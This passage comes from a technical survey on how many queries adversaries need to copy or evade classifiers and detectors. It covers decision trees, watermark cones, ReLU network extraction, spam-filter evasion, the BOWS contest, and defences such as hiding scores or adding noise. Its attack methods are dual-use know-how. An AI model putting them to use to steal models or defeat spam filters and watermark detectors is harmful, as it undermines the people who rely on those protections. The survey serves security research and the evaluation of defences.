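The basic attack recovered every tree whose leaves all had different scores, but it could miss a question when the leaves on both sides had the same score. This is why the query count for the steak survey is low: the attack visited only some of the leaves. The table shows agreement on inputs like those in the training data. On inputs drawn evenly from the whole feature space, the first copy of the spam tree agreed with the original 100% of the time, but it disagreed on about one realistic email in eight, so testing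 it only on random inputs would have missed these errors.

Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract trees from labels alone. They cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that does so for yes-or-no features, using a number of queries polynomial in d and 2 to the power of the tree's depth. This is feasible for a tree of depth 8 but not for one of depth 128. A tree can check an input against a 128-bit key by comparing them bit by bit and rejecting the input at the first mismatch. Such a tree has 129 leaves, only one of which accepts. With labels alone, the adversary has to guess the key. If every leaf has its own score, the tree leaks the key in the same way as the password check that reveals how many leading characters are correct, and the adversary can find the whole key in at most 129 queries.

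### Convex regions

A detector may flag a region that has no convenient formula but is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two flagged inputs lies entirely inside the region. In the plane, convexity is a fairly strong restriction, since a polygon with a few dozen sides can approximate any smooth convex shape well. But in many dimensions, a convex region can have an enormous number of independent details.

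A disc whose edge is divided into six equal arcs shows why. A straight cut between the ends of an arc removes a thin sliver, 13% of the radius deep at its thickest point. The designer can choose whether to remove each sliver, and the region stays convex either way. Removing all six leaves a hexagon. An adversary who wants to know which slivers are missing has to submit six queries, one from inside each sliver, because an input outside a sliver gets the same answer whether or not that sliver was removed.

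The same construction works on a ball in any number of dimensions, where flat cuts remove shallow caps. The number of separate caps of this depth that fit on the ball equals the number of non-overlapping balls that can touch a ball of the same size. This is 6 in two dimensions, 12 in three, 240 in eight, 196,560 in twenty-four and more than a billion in 128. In 128 dimensions, the adversary therefore needs more than a billion queries, even after learning the ball's centre, its radius and the position of every possible cut. The number of caps grows exponentially with the dimension, so any description that covers all such regions must also grow exponentially.

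These caps matter only to an adversary who has to locate the boundary in every direction. In 128 dimensions, a billion of them together hold less than one part in 10²⁹ of the ball's volume, so a copy that ignored all the cuts would pass any test on inputs drawn uniformly from the ball. An adversary who only wants to evade the detector doesn't need to find them. The exponential count is therefore a poor reason to call a convex detector secure.

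A convex region with only a few flat faces has a much shorter full description. Ten faces in 128 dimensions have 1,280 unknowns, and finding them would take about 25,600 queries at 20 per boundary point. But the adversary must first find a starting point on every face, and a face may be as small and hard to hit as one of the caps.

### Cones and noise snakes

Many watermark detectors flag pictures whose features lie in a cone around the secret watermark. They compute the normalised correlation between a picture's features x and the watermark w, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and flag the picture if this exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, the cone contains all features within 60 degrees of w.

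Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, measured the width of such a cone without knowing the watermark. Starting with a marked picture, they repeatedly added a small random vector to its features, keeping each change only if the detector still found the mark. Vectors that point away from the watermark are more likely to push the picture out of the cone, so the ones they kept point slightly towards it on average. The picture becomes almost pure noise, but it stays inside the cone and drifts outward along its surface. Craver and colleagues call the growing vector a noise snake.

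A single snake doesn't reveal the angle of the cone, because the adversary doesn't know where the axis is. Two snakes do. Scale both to length 1 and call them X and Y. Each lies on the surface of the cone at the unknown angle θ from the axis, so each consists of a part of length cos θ along the axis and a part of length sin θ at right angles to it. The sideways parts point in independent random directions, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. They therefore contribute almost nothing to the product of the two snakes, which leaves

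X·Y = cos²θ, or equivalently sin²θ = 1 − X·Y.

The threshold is cos θ, the square root of X·Y. If the product of two snakes is 0.25, for example, the threshold is 0.5.

Craver and colleagues tried this on a detector of their own with a threshold of 0.5. Growing two snakes took 1,016 queries on average. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 2.39 × 10⁻³³, which is the share of directions in 500-dimensional space that lie within 60 degrees of a given direction.

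To calculate the rate, the adversary needs the number of features as well as the angle. Craver and colleagues estimated the number of features by adding noise of two different strengths to the watermark and recording how often the detector still responded. The expected relationship between the two response rates depends on the number of features, so they chose the number that best fitted the measured rates. The whole procedure took thousands of queries. A snake's length grows exponentially with the number of queries, but slowly. The best step was about 16% of the snake's current length for 1,000 features and 6% for 9,000, and the number of queries needed to grow a snake to a useful length was roughly proportional to the number of features.

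The 1,016 queries recovered the threshold but not the watermark, which is the detector's main secret. Recovering the watermark takes more queries, but a cone is no harder to recover than a flat boundary once the adversary knows that the detector uses normalised correlation. The detector ignores the length of x, so the adversary can scale every boundary point to length 1. If the watermark w also has length 1, all the scaled points satisfy w·x = τ, where τ is the threshold, and this equation describes a flat surface. With 128 features, 128 boundary points determine both the watermark and the threshold, which takes 2,560 queries at 20 per point. The detector with 500 features would take 10,000.

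### Identifying a watermark's features by hand

All these counts assume that the adversary knows which features the detector uses. Craver's team had to find this out in a contest to defeat an unknown image watermark, where entrants had three marked pictures and online access to the detector. The team guessed that the detector used one of a few common ways to turn pixels into features, and built a test picture for each.

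The tests relied on a watermark's ability to survive certain kinds of damage far better than expected, which Craver and Yu (2007) call superrobustness in *Reverse-engineering a detector with false alarms*. If a change ruins a picture for human viewers but leaves the watermark intact, the detector probably doesn't use whatever the change destroyed. The team submitted one picture damaged almost beyond recognition, and the detector still found the mark. This pattern of survival pointed to a transform that splits the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block by the strength of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine.

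The team then removed groups of these patterns from every block to find which groups the detector did not need. There were too many possible groups to test them all, but designers usually choose coarse and medium patterns that form a neat shape in the 8-by-8 table, such as a triangle or a square. The team removed the largest regions of these shapes that it could while keeping the mark detectable. The 12 patterns left in each block were the ones the detector used. A 512-by-512-pixel picture has 4,096 blocks, so the detector used 49,152 features instead of 262,144 pixels.

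According to Craver and colleagues, working by hand took dozens of queries, while their automatic methods took hundreds or thousands. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the team working by hand was looking for the set of features, while the automatic methods estimated a threshold and the number of features. Still, most of the saving came from knowledge that didn't come from queries. A designer could choose from a huge number of feature sets, but few of them are likely, as with passwords. Counting every design as equally plausible will therefore overstate how well an unknown algorithm protects the detector.

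### Neural networks that return scores

Many neural networks consist of neurons called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The first layer of neurons takes the features as inputs, the second takes the outputs of the first, and so on. The network's score changes linearly with the features until a neuron switches between zero and a positive output, which puts a kink in the score.

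Suppose a network for the small filter contains the neuron max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 12) and multiplies its output by 2 in the final score. The point with 3 links and 3 capitalised words lies exactly on the kink. If the adversary adds links from there, this neuron raises the score by 6 per link, and if the adversary removes links, it contributes nothing. The slope therefore changes by 6 at the kink for links, and by 2 for capitalised words. The other neurons don't affect these two numbers, because their contributions have the same slope on both sides of this point. The ratio of 6 to 2 gives the neuron's weights, 3 and 1, up to a common factor.

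To find kinks, the adversary follows a straight line through the feature space and compares the slope of the score at both ends. If the slopes differ, at least one kink lies between them, and halving the interval helps locate it. Measuring the change in slope for every feature gives the sizes of all the weights of one neuron, and moving two features together shows whether their weights have the same sign. The adversary still doesn't know on which side of the kink the neuron is active, because max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 12) and max(0, 12 − 3x₁ − x₂) have their kinks in the same place and cause the same changes in slope. Once the adversary has resolved this and knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one.

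Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* and compared it to an attack on a cipher. Like a neural network, a cipher passes its input through alternating linear and non-linear steps that depend on a secret. But cryptographers spent decades making ciphers resist attackers who choose the inputs, while neural network designers aim for accuracy and usually don't consider such attackers.

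Copying a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters took less than an hour and about 3 million (2²¹·⁵) queries, or about 30 per parameter. The copy's score differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. Copying a smaller network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. The attack assumes that the adversary knows the number and size of the layers, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and receives the network's raw score with 64-bit precision.

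In 2020, the attack also required piecewise linear neurons, because smooth ones have no kinks. That limit seems to have weakened since then, as *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites work on extracting networks with various kinds of neurons.

### Neural networks that return only labels

An adversary who sees only labels can't measure the slope of a score, but the kinks also bend the decision boundary. The boundary is flat until it crosses a kink, where a neuron switches on or off. The adversary finds a boundary point by binary search, then finds more boundary points around it to measure which way that flat piece faces. They follow the piece until the boundary bends, then measure which way the next piece faces. Each bend gives partial information about the weights of the neuron that caused it. Several bends caused by the same neuron determine those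 weights up to a common factor, which may be negative. The sign of this factor shows which side of the kink switches the neuron on.

The sign was the hard part to recover. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from labels alone. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the resources needed for its sign recovery grow exponentially.

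*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented by Carlini, Adi Shamir and others at Eurocrypt 2025, reduced the running time to polynomial. The method starts at a bend and walks along the boundary in two opposite directions, one for each possible sign of the neuron. Moving to the side where the neuron is on usually affects later layers sooner, so the shorter walk indicates the sign. A single walk is unreliable, so the method combines walks from 100 to 1,000 bends.

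For the networks trained on real data, the team tested this step using a program with access to the target's internals, which a real attacker lacks. They later added a full attack using only labels, but tested it only on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues point out that this network's weights were exactly perpendicular and that each neuron was on for about half the inputs. Both properties make the signs much easier to find.

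There is also doubt about whether such attacks are always polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a single neuron that is on for nearly every input can block the attack. Such a neuron rarely switches, so it causes almost no bends in the boundary, but ignoring it makes the copy noticeably wrong. Finding an input that switches it becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

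In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of deep networks trained on real data. Their method for finding signs needs no extra queries, because it reuses the measured directions of the boundary on the two sides of each bend. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the boundary's direction, and this contribution can be detected statistically over about 50 bends. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, whereas the walking method got 337 right from the same bends. However, that test supplied the bends and weights without errors, and the complete attacks were on much narrower networks, with 16 neurons per layer.

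| Training pictures | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 2³²·³¹ (5.3 billion) | 98.477% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 2³⁶·⁶² (106 billion) | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 2³²·³⁰ (5.3 billion) | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 2³⁶·⁶² (106 billion) | 99.744% |

The attacks used nearly all their queries to collect bends, 20,000 bends for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six. Each bend took about 265,000 queries because the adversary has to measure the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend in 784 dimensions. These networks have only about 14,000 parameters, so the attacks needed between 390,000 and 7.5 million queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the network with one hidden layer that returned scores.

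The reported running times are just over two minutes to recover the weights and signs of the first network and about an hour to recover the weights of the second, but they exclude the time spent on queries. On the Amazon service that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a query took about a tenth of a second and cost $0.0001. At that rate, 5.3 billion queries sent one after another would take 17 years and cost about $530,000. The 106 billion queries for a six-layer network would cost over $10 million. An adversary could save time by searching for many bends in parallel, but the queries would cost the same.

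The agreement figures need caution because Ito and colleagues compared the networks on 100,000 inputs of random noise, which look nothing like digits or clothes. They left out neurons that were on for at most 1% of these inputs, and some of those could matter more for real pictures. But every weight they did recover was accurate to about five decimal places. The attack still assumes that the adversary knows the network's layout and can submit arbitrary real numbers to a network that computes with high precision. Two other papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, describe attempts to extract networks without knowing their layout.

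An adversary who only wants an approximate copy needs far fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained copies of networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons on randomly chosen inputs and their labels. With 108,200 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of realistic inputs and 98.24% of uniformly drawn ones. When the copies were trained on scores instead of labels, 5,410 queries were enough for more than 99.9% agreement. These networks are much smaller than those of Ito and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the billions of queries are clearly for recovering the weights, which is more than most adversaries want.

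If a computer stores each of the 14,000 parameters as a 32-bit number, the secret is about 450,000 bits long. Guessing a key of that length would take far more than 106 billion queries, which is about the average number of guesses needed to find a 38-bit key.

### Query costs by family

The table below lists the query counts, for 128 features unless otherwise noted. The calculated counts for continuous features assume 20 queries per boundary point, and the measured counts come from experiments on particular detectors.

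| Family and goal | Answer | Queries | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, starting from one flagged input | Label | 128 | Calculated |
| Cone, threshold only (500 features) | Label | 1,016 on average | Measured |
| Radial basis function machine, copy with 99% agreement (2 to 112 features) | Label | 2,050 on average | Measured |
| Linear boundary | Label | 2,560 | Calculated |
| Cone, watermark and threshold | Label | 2,560 | Calculated |
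| List of rules with two features each | Label | 8,128 | Calculated |
| Quadratic boundary | Score | 8,385 | Calculated |
| Decision tree with 318 leaves (31 features) | Score that identifies the leaf | 29,609 to 101,057 | Measured |
| Quadratic boundary | Label | 168,000 | Calculated |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer of 128 neurons (784 features) | Score | 3 million | Measured |
| Convex region, boundary within 13% of the radius in every direction | Label | More than 1 billion | Calculated |
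| ReLU network, four hidden layers of 16 neurons (784 features) | Label | 5.3 billion | Measured |
| ReLU network, six hidden layers of 16 neurons (784 features) | Label | 106 billion | Measured |
| Detector that flags all inputs but two, starting from one of them | Label | 1.7 × 10³⁸ on average | Calculated |

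## Finding one undetected input without learning the boundary

Some of these counts reach billions because the adversary is trying to learn the whole boundary. A spammer needs only one message that gets through and still sells the product. Lowd and Meek built their theory around this goal. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues later showed that an adversary can sometimes achieve it in a few thousand queries when learning the whole boundary would take exponentially many.

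### Minimal adversarial cost

Lowd and Meek score a message by how far it departs from the spammer's ideal one, weighting each change by how much it hurts the spammer. Removing the product's name, for example, would add more to the score than removing most other words. A detector's minimal adversarial cost is the lowest score of any message it does not flag.

Suppose the spammer's ideal message has 5 links and 4 capitalised words, and each item removed costs 1. The small filter gives it a score of 19, which must fall to 12 or less. Removing three links is enough, and removing any two items lowers the score by at most 6, so the minimal adversarial cost is 3. If removing a link cost 10 instead, the lowest-cost solution would be to remove all four capitalised words and one link, at a cost of 14. The best message changes even though the boundary stays the same.

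Lowd and Meek call their learnability criterion ACRE, for adversarial classifier reverse engineering. A family of detectors is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost unflagged input with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the description lengths of the detector and the adversary's two starting examples. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost of at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

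This criterion doesn't limit how much a copy may disagree with the original, because the adversary doesn't need a copy. Someone learning the boundary has to keep querying until the remaining candidates agree on nearly all inputs, but an evader can stop once one input close enough to the intended attack is unflagged under all of them, even if they disagree on many others. Nelson and colleagues therefore consider "reverse engineering" a misnomer and call the problem near-optimal evasion.

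For linear detectors with continuous features, Lowd and Meek do estimate the weights first. The adversary then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, since any other change would lower the score less for the same cost. Evasion still requires less knowledge than extraction. A feature with a very small weight can't have the highest ratio unless its cost is also very low, so the adversary can use the known costs to decide which weights to ignore. An adversary who wanted all the weights would have to know in advance how small they could be.

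### Evading a filter with yes-or-no features

When a linear filter uses yes-or-no features, deciding whether a feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, and so is finding the sign of its weight in the worst case. Lowd and Meek nevertheless prove that these filters are ACRE 2-learnable if every change counts equally, which means the adversary can always find an unflagged message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

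Their algorithm starts with an unflagged message and finds the changes that separate it from the ideal one. It tries undoing each change and replacing each pair of changes with a single different one. It keeps any step that leaves the message unflagged, which reduces the number of changes by one, and stops when no such step remains.

Suppose the ideal message scores 6 points too many, and the adversary gets it through by adding three words that each lower the score by 2 points. Two other words would each lower it by 3 points, so two changes would be enough. But undoing one of the three changes leaves a reduction of only 4 points, and replacing two of them with one of the better words leaves a reduction of only 5. The algorithm therefore stops at three changes, 1.5 times the minimum.

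The algorithm can't stop at a message with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If an unflagged message with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would be effective enough to replace two of the current ones, and the algorithm would have found that replacement. It doesn't need to learn the sign of a weight that makes no difference to the messages it tries.

With 128 features and 20 current changes, there are 190 pairs of changes and 108 possible replacements for each, so checking all the single and paired steps takes up to 20,540 queries. Lowd and Meek used shortcuts to avoid many of these checks in their experiments on Hotmail messages. The median successful attack changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list, and in each setting this was within 17% of the minimum. The worst attack changed 50% more words than necessary, while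 the theorem allows 100%.

Attacks that used fewer queries sometimes changed more words. Against the naive Bayes filter, using the 1,000 most common words instead of 23,000 dictionary words cut the median number of queries by about 90% but raised the median number of changed words from 23 to 34. An evaluator who reported only the query count would miss that the resulting message was worse for the spammer.

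### Detectors with a convex class

Nelson and colleagues extend these results to every detector whose flagged or unflagged inputs form a convex region. This includes linear detectors, where both regions are convex, and detectors that flag the inputs inside a cone or a ball.

If the flagged region is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the adversary needs to search only along the features' axes. With two features, the messages within a given cost of the ideal one form a diamond, and each corner differs from the ideal message in only one feature. If the detector flags all four corners, it also flags everything inside the diamond, because the flagged region is convex. If it passes a corner, the adversary has an unflagged message at that cost.

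For the small filter with fractional values allowed, the diamond at cost 2 around the message (5, 4) has corners at (3, 4), (7, 4), (5, 2) and (5, 6). The filter flags all four, so no message within cost 2 can get through. At cost 3, the corner (2, 4) does get through. The minimum cost is therefore between 2 and 3, and the adversary can repeatedly halve this interval to close in on the true value, 2.33.

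With n features, the diamond has 2n corners, so each round takes at most 2n queries. Suppose the adversary knows that no input below cost C⁺ gets through and has an unflagged input at cost C⁻. The number of rounds needed to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up.

For 128 features, a starting ratio of 1,000 and an ε of 0.01, L is 10, and the adversary needs at most 2 × 128 × 10 = 2,560 queries. For a linear detector, the starting examples rule out up to half the corners, which reduces the 2,560 queries to as few as 1,280. Learning a convex boundary to within 13% of the radius in every direction can take more than a billion queries.

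Nelson and colleagues also give a version that combines a deep search in one direction with checks of all the others, so the number of queries grows with n√L instead of nL. They prove that any method needs at least n queries in the worst case, or 128 here, which leaves little room for improvement. An adversary without an unflagged example can find one by testing larger and larger diamonds. If the minimum is a million times C⁺, this takes at most five rounds, or 1,280 queries.

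When the unflagged region is the convex one, as with an anomaly detector that passes everything inside a sphere around normal traffic, testing the diamond's corners is not enough because the diamond may touch the sphere between two corners. Nelson and colleagues use a random walk through the unflagged region, which takes roughly n⁵ queries for n features. This growth is polynomial, but for 128 features n⁵ is about 34 billion, which is too many queries to be practical.

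### Costs for which the bound fails

The argument about corners depends on measuring cost as a sum of changes. If cost is straight-line distance instead, the inputs within a given cost form a ball. In 128 dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside the diamond has a radius only 1/√128, or about 9%, of the distance from the center to the corners. Testing the corners then guarantees finding an undetected input only within about 11 times the minimum cost.

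Testing more directions would help, but the number required grows exponentially. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for a convex flagged region and straight-line distance, any method needs at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((n − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. The table applies this to 128 features, together with the general minimum of n queries.

| Cost allowed, as a multiple of the minimum | Minimum queries in the worst case |
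|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 2 | 74 million |
| 3 | 1,670 |
| 5 | 128 |

The first figure is larger than the number of possible 128-bit keys because a convex region can have a shallow cut in any of an enormous number of directions, and the adversary has to find the one that comes closest to the ideal input. This obstacle is much smaller for an adversary willing to accept three times the minimum cost. The bound also covers the whole family of convex detectors and may be a poor guide to a particular one. Against a linear detector, for example, the adversary can recover the weights with a few thousand queries and calculate the nearest unflagged input.

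A similar exponential bound holds if distance is measured by the largest change to any single feature and the adversary wants to stay below twice the minimum distance. If the unflagged region is convex, however, the random-walk method also works for straight-line distance.

All these results assume that the adversary knows the features and can submit any point, which Nelson and colleagues admit may not be true in practice. The adversary's queries also surround the ideal message, which would help anyone monitoring them guess what the adversary wants.

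### The BOWS contest

The contest Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) tested evasion in public from December 2005 to June 2006. Piva and Barni (2007), in *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest*, say it aimed to find out how and when a massive worldwide attack could break an image watermark while keeping image quality as high as possible. Participants received three watermarked greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and could upload altered versions to a detector that reported whether the watermark was still there.

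The contest measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared change m in a pixel's brightness:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / m) decibels (dB).

A higher decibel value means a smaller change to the picture. At 30 dB, the typical pixel has changed by about 8 brightness levels out of 255, and every additional 20 dB divides the typical change by ten. Participants had to remove the watermark from all three pictures while staying above 30 dB, and the participant with the highest average won.

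The organisers initially allowed 40 queries a day from each internet address, according to Westfeld's *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (2006). They raised the limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March. Nobody met the requirements in the first six weeks. The first phase, which offered a prize, ended on 15 March 2006. The organisers then revealed the algorithm and kept the detector open for another three months.

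Craver's team won the first phase with an average of 39.22 dB, after identifying the detector's features by hand. *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes a quirk that made the detector sensitive to spikes of noise. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) compares the team's result with attacks that relied more on queries. The table includes Comesaña and Pérez-González's two attacks, and the queries in its last row are estimated at 20 per boundary point.

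| Attack | Queries | PSNR for the three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Earl's boundary search | Slightly over 1,500 | About 38, 35 and 36 dB |
| Westfeld's boundary search | About 100,000 per picture | 60.7, 57.1 and 57.3 dB |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González, guessing the key | None to find the key | 53.5, 56.1 and 56.9 dB |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González, boundary search | About 5 million per picture (estimated) | 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB |

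With more queries, these attacks can remove the mark with less damage to the picture. Westfeld could remove it by adding random noise, but this left the picture at only 17 to 20 dB. His refined search brought one picture to 49 dB after about 2,500 queries and to almost 61 dB after about 100,000. By then, almost 95% of its pixels were unchanged, and the typical change was over a hundred times smaller than with random noise. At 3,000 queries a day, 100,000 queries take about a month, but they would have taken almost seven years at the original limit of 40 a day.

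Measuring picture quality by PSNR also made some evasions look harder than they were. Westfeld found that rotating the pictures by 0.2 to 0.6 degrees removed the watermark. A viewer would hardly notice the rotation, but it changes nearly every pixel, so the PSNR was only 23 to 29 dB and the pictures did not qualify. An evaluator judging visible damage would have counted this as an easy and successful attack.

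Comesaña and Pérez-González searched the watermark's boundary and also guessed its key. They ran a publicly available program for reading such watermarks on the three pictures, trying one key after another until all three produced the same message. This took nine days on a shared computer, and the key was 7,168. It therefore gave about as little protection as a random 13-bit key, which has only 8,192 possible values. A random 128-bit key would have made guessing the key hopeless, but the boundary would have been no harder to find.

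The key was also more useful than an evading picture, because it would have let them remove or forge the watermark in other pictures with almost no extra effort. They used the key to run the detector on their own computers, where the contest's limits did not apply. Their boundary search needed no knowledge of the algorithm, and they stopped after one round of improvement. They found that computing 4,096 of the 262,144 directions used in that round was enough for over 40 dB. At 20 queries per direction, that is about 82,000 queries.

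An input that only just crosses the boundary may not stay across it. When a reviewer captured the altered pictures from the PDF of the paper, the detector found the watermark again in two of them. Comesaña and Pérez-González think the capture smoothed the pictures and so removed more of the attack than of the watermark. An evader whose picture must stay undetected after copying therefore has to change it more.

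### Image classifiers that return only labels

Researchers have developed similar searches for deep image classifiers. Methods from 2018 to 2020, including HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT and RayS, use only the classifier's labels to look for a small change to an image that alters its label. Newer methods mostly aim to use fewer queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds hints from other models, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also aims to reduce the number of queries. *GuidedRay* (2026) covers targeted attacks, which seek a particular wrong label. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't matter for a detector, because it has only one wrong label to give.

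Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, report that their method needs fewer queries than 13 others on two standard image datasets, but they still call the number of queries a major obstacle to practical use. How serious it is depends on the service. At Amazon's 2016 price, 2,000 queries would have cost 20 cents, but under the first BOWS limit they would have taken 50 days.

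Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, gave an attacker this budget of 2,000 yes-or-no queries per picture. They tested Broken Arrows, a watermark detector from 2008, and two recent neural detectors, Videoseal and TrustMark, on 200 pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They set every detector to a false-alarm rate of one in a million and made all the watermarks equally strong.

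The attacker evaded both neural detectors with much less damage to the pictures than was needed to evade Broken Arrows. To succeed on every picture, the attack on Broken Arrows needed a change almost 15 dB larger, so the typical pixel changed by more than five times as much. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack was designed for locally flat boundaries, and the boundary of Broken Arrows fits that description better than a neural network's does.

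One proposed explanation is that the attacker's first boundary points for Broken Arrows were further from the marked picture, and a search that begins badly improves slowly. The nearest unflagged pictures were also further away. With full knowledge of the detectors, including the key of Broken Arrows, the attacker needed changes of about 40 dB for Broken Arrows and nearly 60 dB for the neural detectors, where a higher figure means a smaller change. The smallest pixel change that avoided detection was therefore roughly ten times as large for Broken Arrows.

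The number of dimensions in the secret does not explain this result. Broken Arrows compares pictures with its watermark in a secret space of 128 dimensions, while Videoseal uses 256 and TrustMark 100. The comparison covers only one use of the neural methods, and their designers built these methods mainly to carry long messages. Gesny and Giboulot also left out rotation, cropping and other geometric changes.

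### A minimum for evasion

In *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020), Gluch and Urbanke prove a lower bound on the number of queries an adversary needs to attack about as successfully as one who knows the whole classifier. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, which is high when training could have produced many different boundaries and no single attack works against most of them.

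The counting argument that gave the minimum number of queries for recovering a linear boundary also gives a minimum for evasion. After q yes-or-no answers, the adversary's final choice can be one of at most 2^q inputs. If no single input evades more than a share s of the plausible detectors, the chance of success is at most 2^q · s. To be certain of success, the adversary therefore needs at least log₂(1/s) queries.

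A change of twice the minimum straight-line length evades the detector with 128 weights only if it points within 60 degrees of the best direction. If every direction of the weights is equally likely, any one change of that length evades about 8 in 10 billion such detectors, so an adversary who already knows the distance to the boundary needs at least 31 queries. To get within 10% of the minimum, the change must point within about 25 degrees of the best direction, and the bound rises to 166 queries.

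Both numbers are well below the 844 answers needed to recover the direction of the weights to within 0.01. At 11 times the minimum length, a random change evades the detector about 15% of the time, so an adversary who can tolerate a change that large needs about seven attempts on average.

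## Defences that raise the number of queries

Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, without affecting honest users. A detector's owner has no equivalent defence, and can only make each answer less informative, complicate the boundary, or restrict who may query the detector and how often. Each of these measures reduces accuracy, inconveniences users or takes more computing time. To judge a defence, an evaluator therefore needs to know both how many times more queries an attacker must make and how much the defence burdens honest users.

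### Hiding the scores

The simplest defence is to return only labels. For a linear detector, this raises the number of queries from n + 1 to roughly n · log(1/ε). *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes this as a change from solving linear equations to active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. With 128 weights and a tolerance of 0.01, the best method described above needs 2,286 queries instead of 129, an increase by a factor of about 18. This factor depends on the tolerance and hardly at all on the number of weights.

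Withholding the confidence value also takes it away from honest users, so a mail program can no longer put doubtful messages in a separate folder. Cloud providers seem to have considered this loss too great. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft as all returning confidence scores for two-class classifiers, although Tramèr and colleagues had already published their attack.

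Rounding the probabilities raises the number of queries less than returning only labels does. A probability rounded to two decimals can take 101 values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits. By the same counting argument that shows an adversary needs at least 844 labels, the minimum is only 127 rounded probabilities. If the small filter were a logistic regression, rounding would turn most of its answers into 0.00 or 1.00, but messages scoring between 7 and 17 would still get values in between. An adversary who has found one boundary point can keep their queries in that range.

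Another defence in the 2022 framework distorts the probabilities as much as possible without changing the most likely class. The adversary can ignore the probabilities and use the labels, so this can't add more queries than hiding the scores would. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) studies language models that reveal scores only for their K most likely outputs. This restriction doesn't help protect a detector, because its two classes have probabilities that add up to 1, so either one reveals the other.

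### Random noise in the answers

Suppose the detector flips each answer independently with probability ρ. A label then carries at most

1 − ρ · log₂(1/ρ) − (1 − ρ) · log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits.

For ρ = 10% this is 0.53 bits, so the minimum of 844 queries rises to about 1,590. The table gives the minimum for other rates.

| Answers flipped | Bits per answer, at most | Minimum queries for 128 weights |
|---|---|---|
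| None | 1 | 844 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 918 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1,590 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3,030 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 29,000 |

Honest users get wrong answers at the same rate as the attacker. A spam filter that misfiles one message in ten is already hard to sell. At an error rate of 40% it is barely better than a coin toss, yet the minimum number of queries an attacker needs rises only 34-fold.

Chen and colleagues show that noise need not disrupt actual attacks much more than these minimums imply. Their method for two features starts by treating all directions of the weights as equally likely. Each query splits the probability in half. If the noise rate is 10%, the method multiplies the probability of every direction that agrees with the answer by 1.8 and that of every other direction by 0.2. A false answer therefore makes the true direction less likely without ruling it out, and later answers can make it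 more likely again. Each answer gives 0.53 bits on average, so a search that takes 18 answers without noise should take about 34, and the whole attack on 128 weights about 4,300, plus a margin for unlucky runs.

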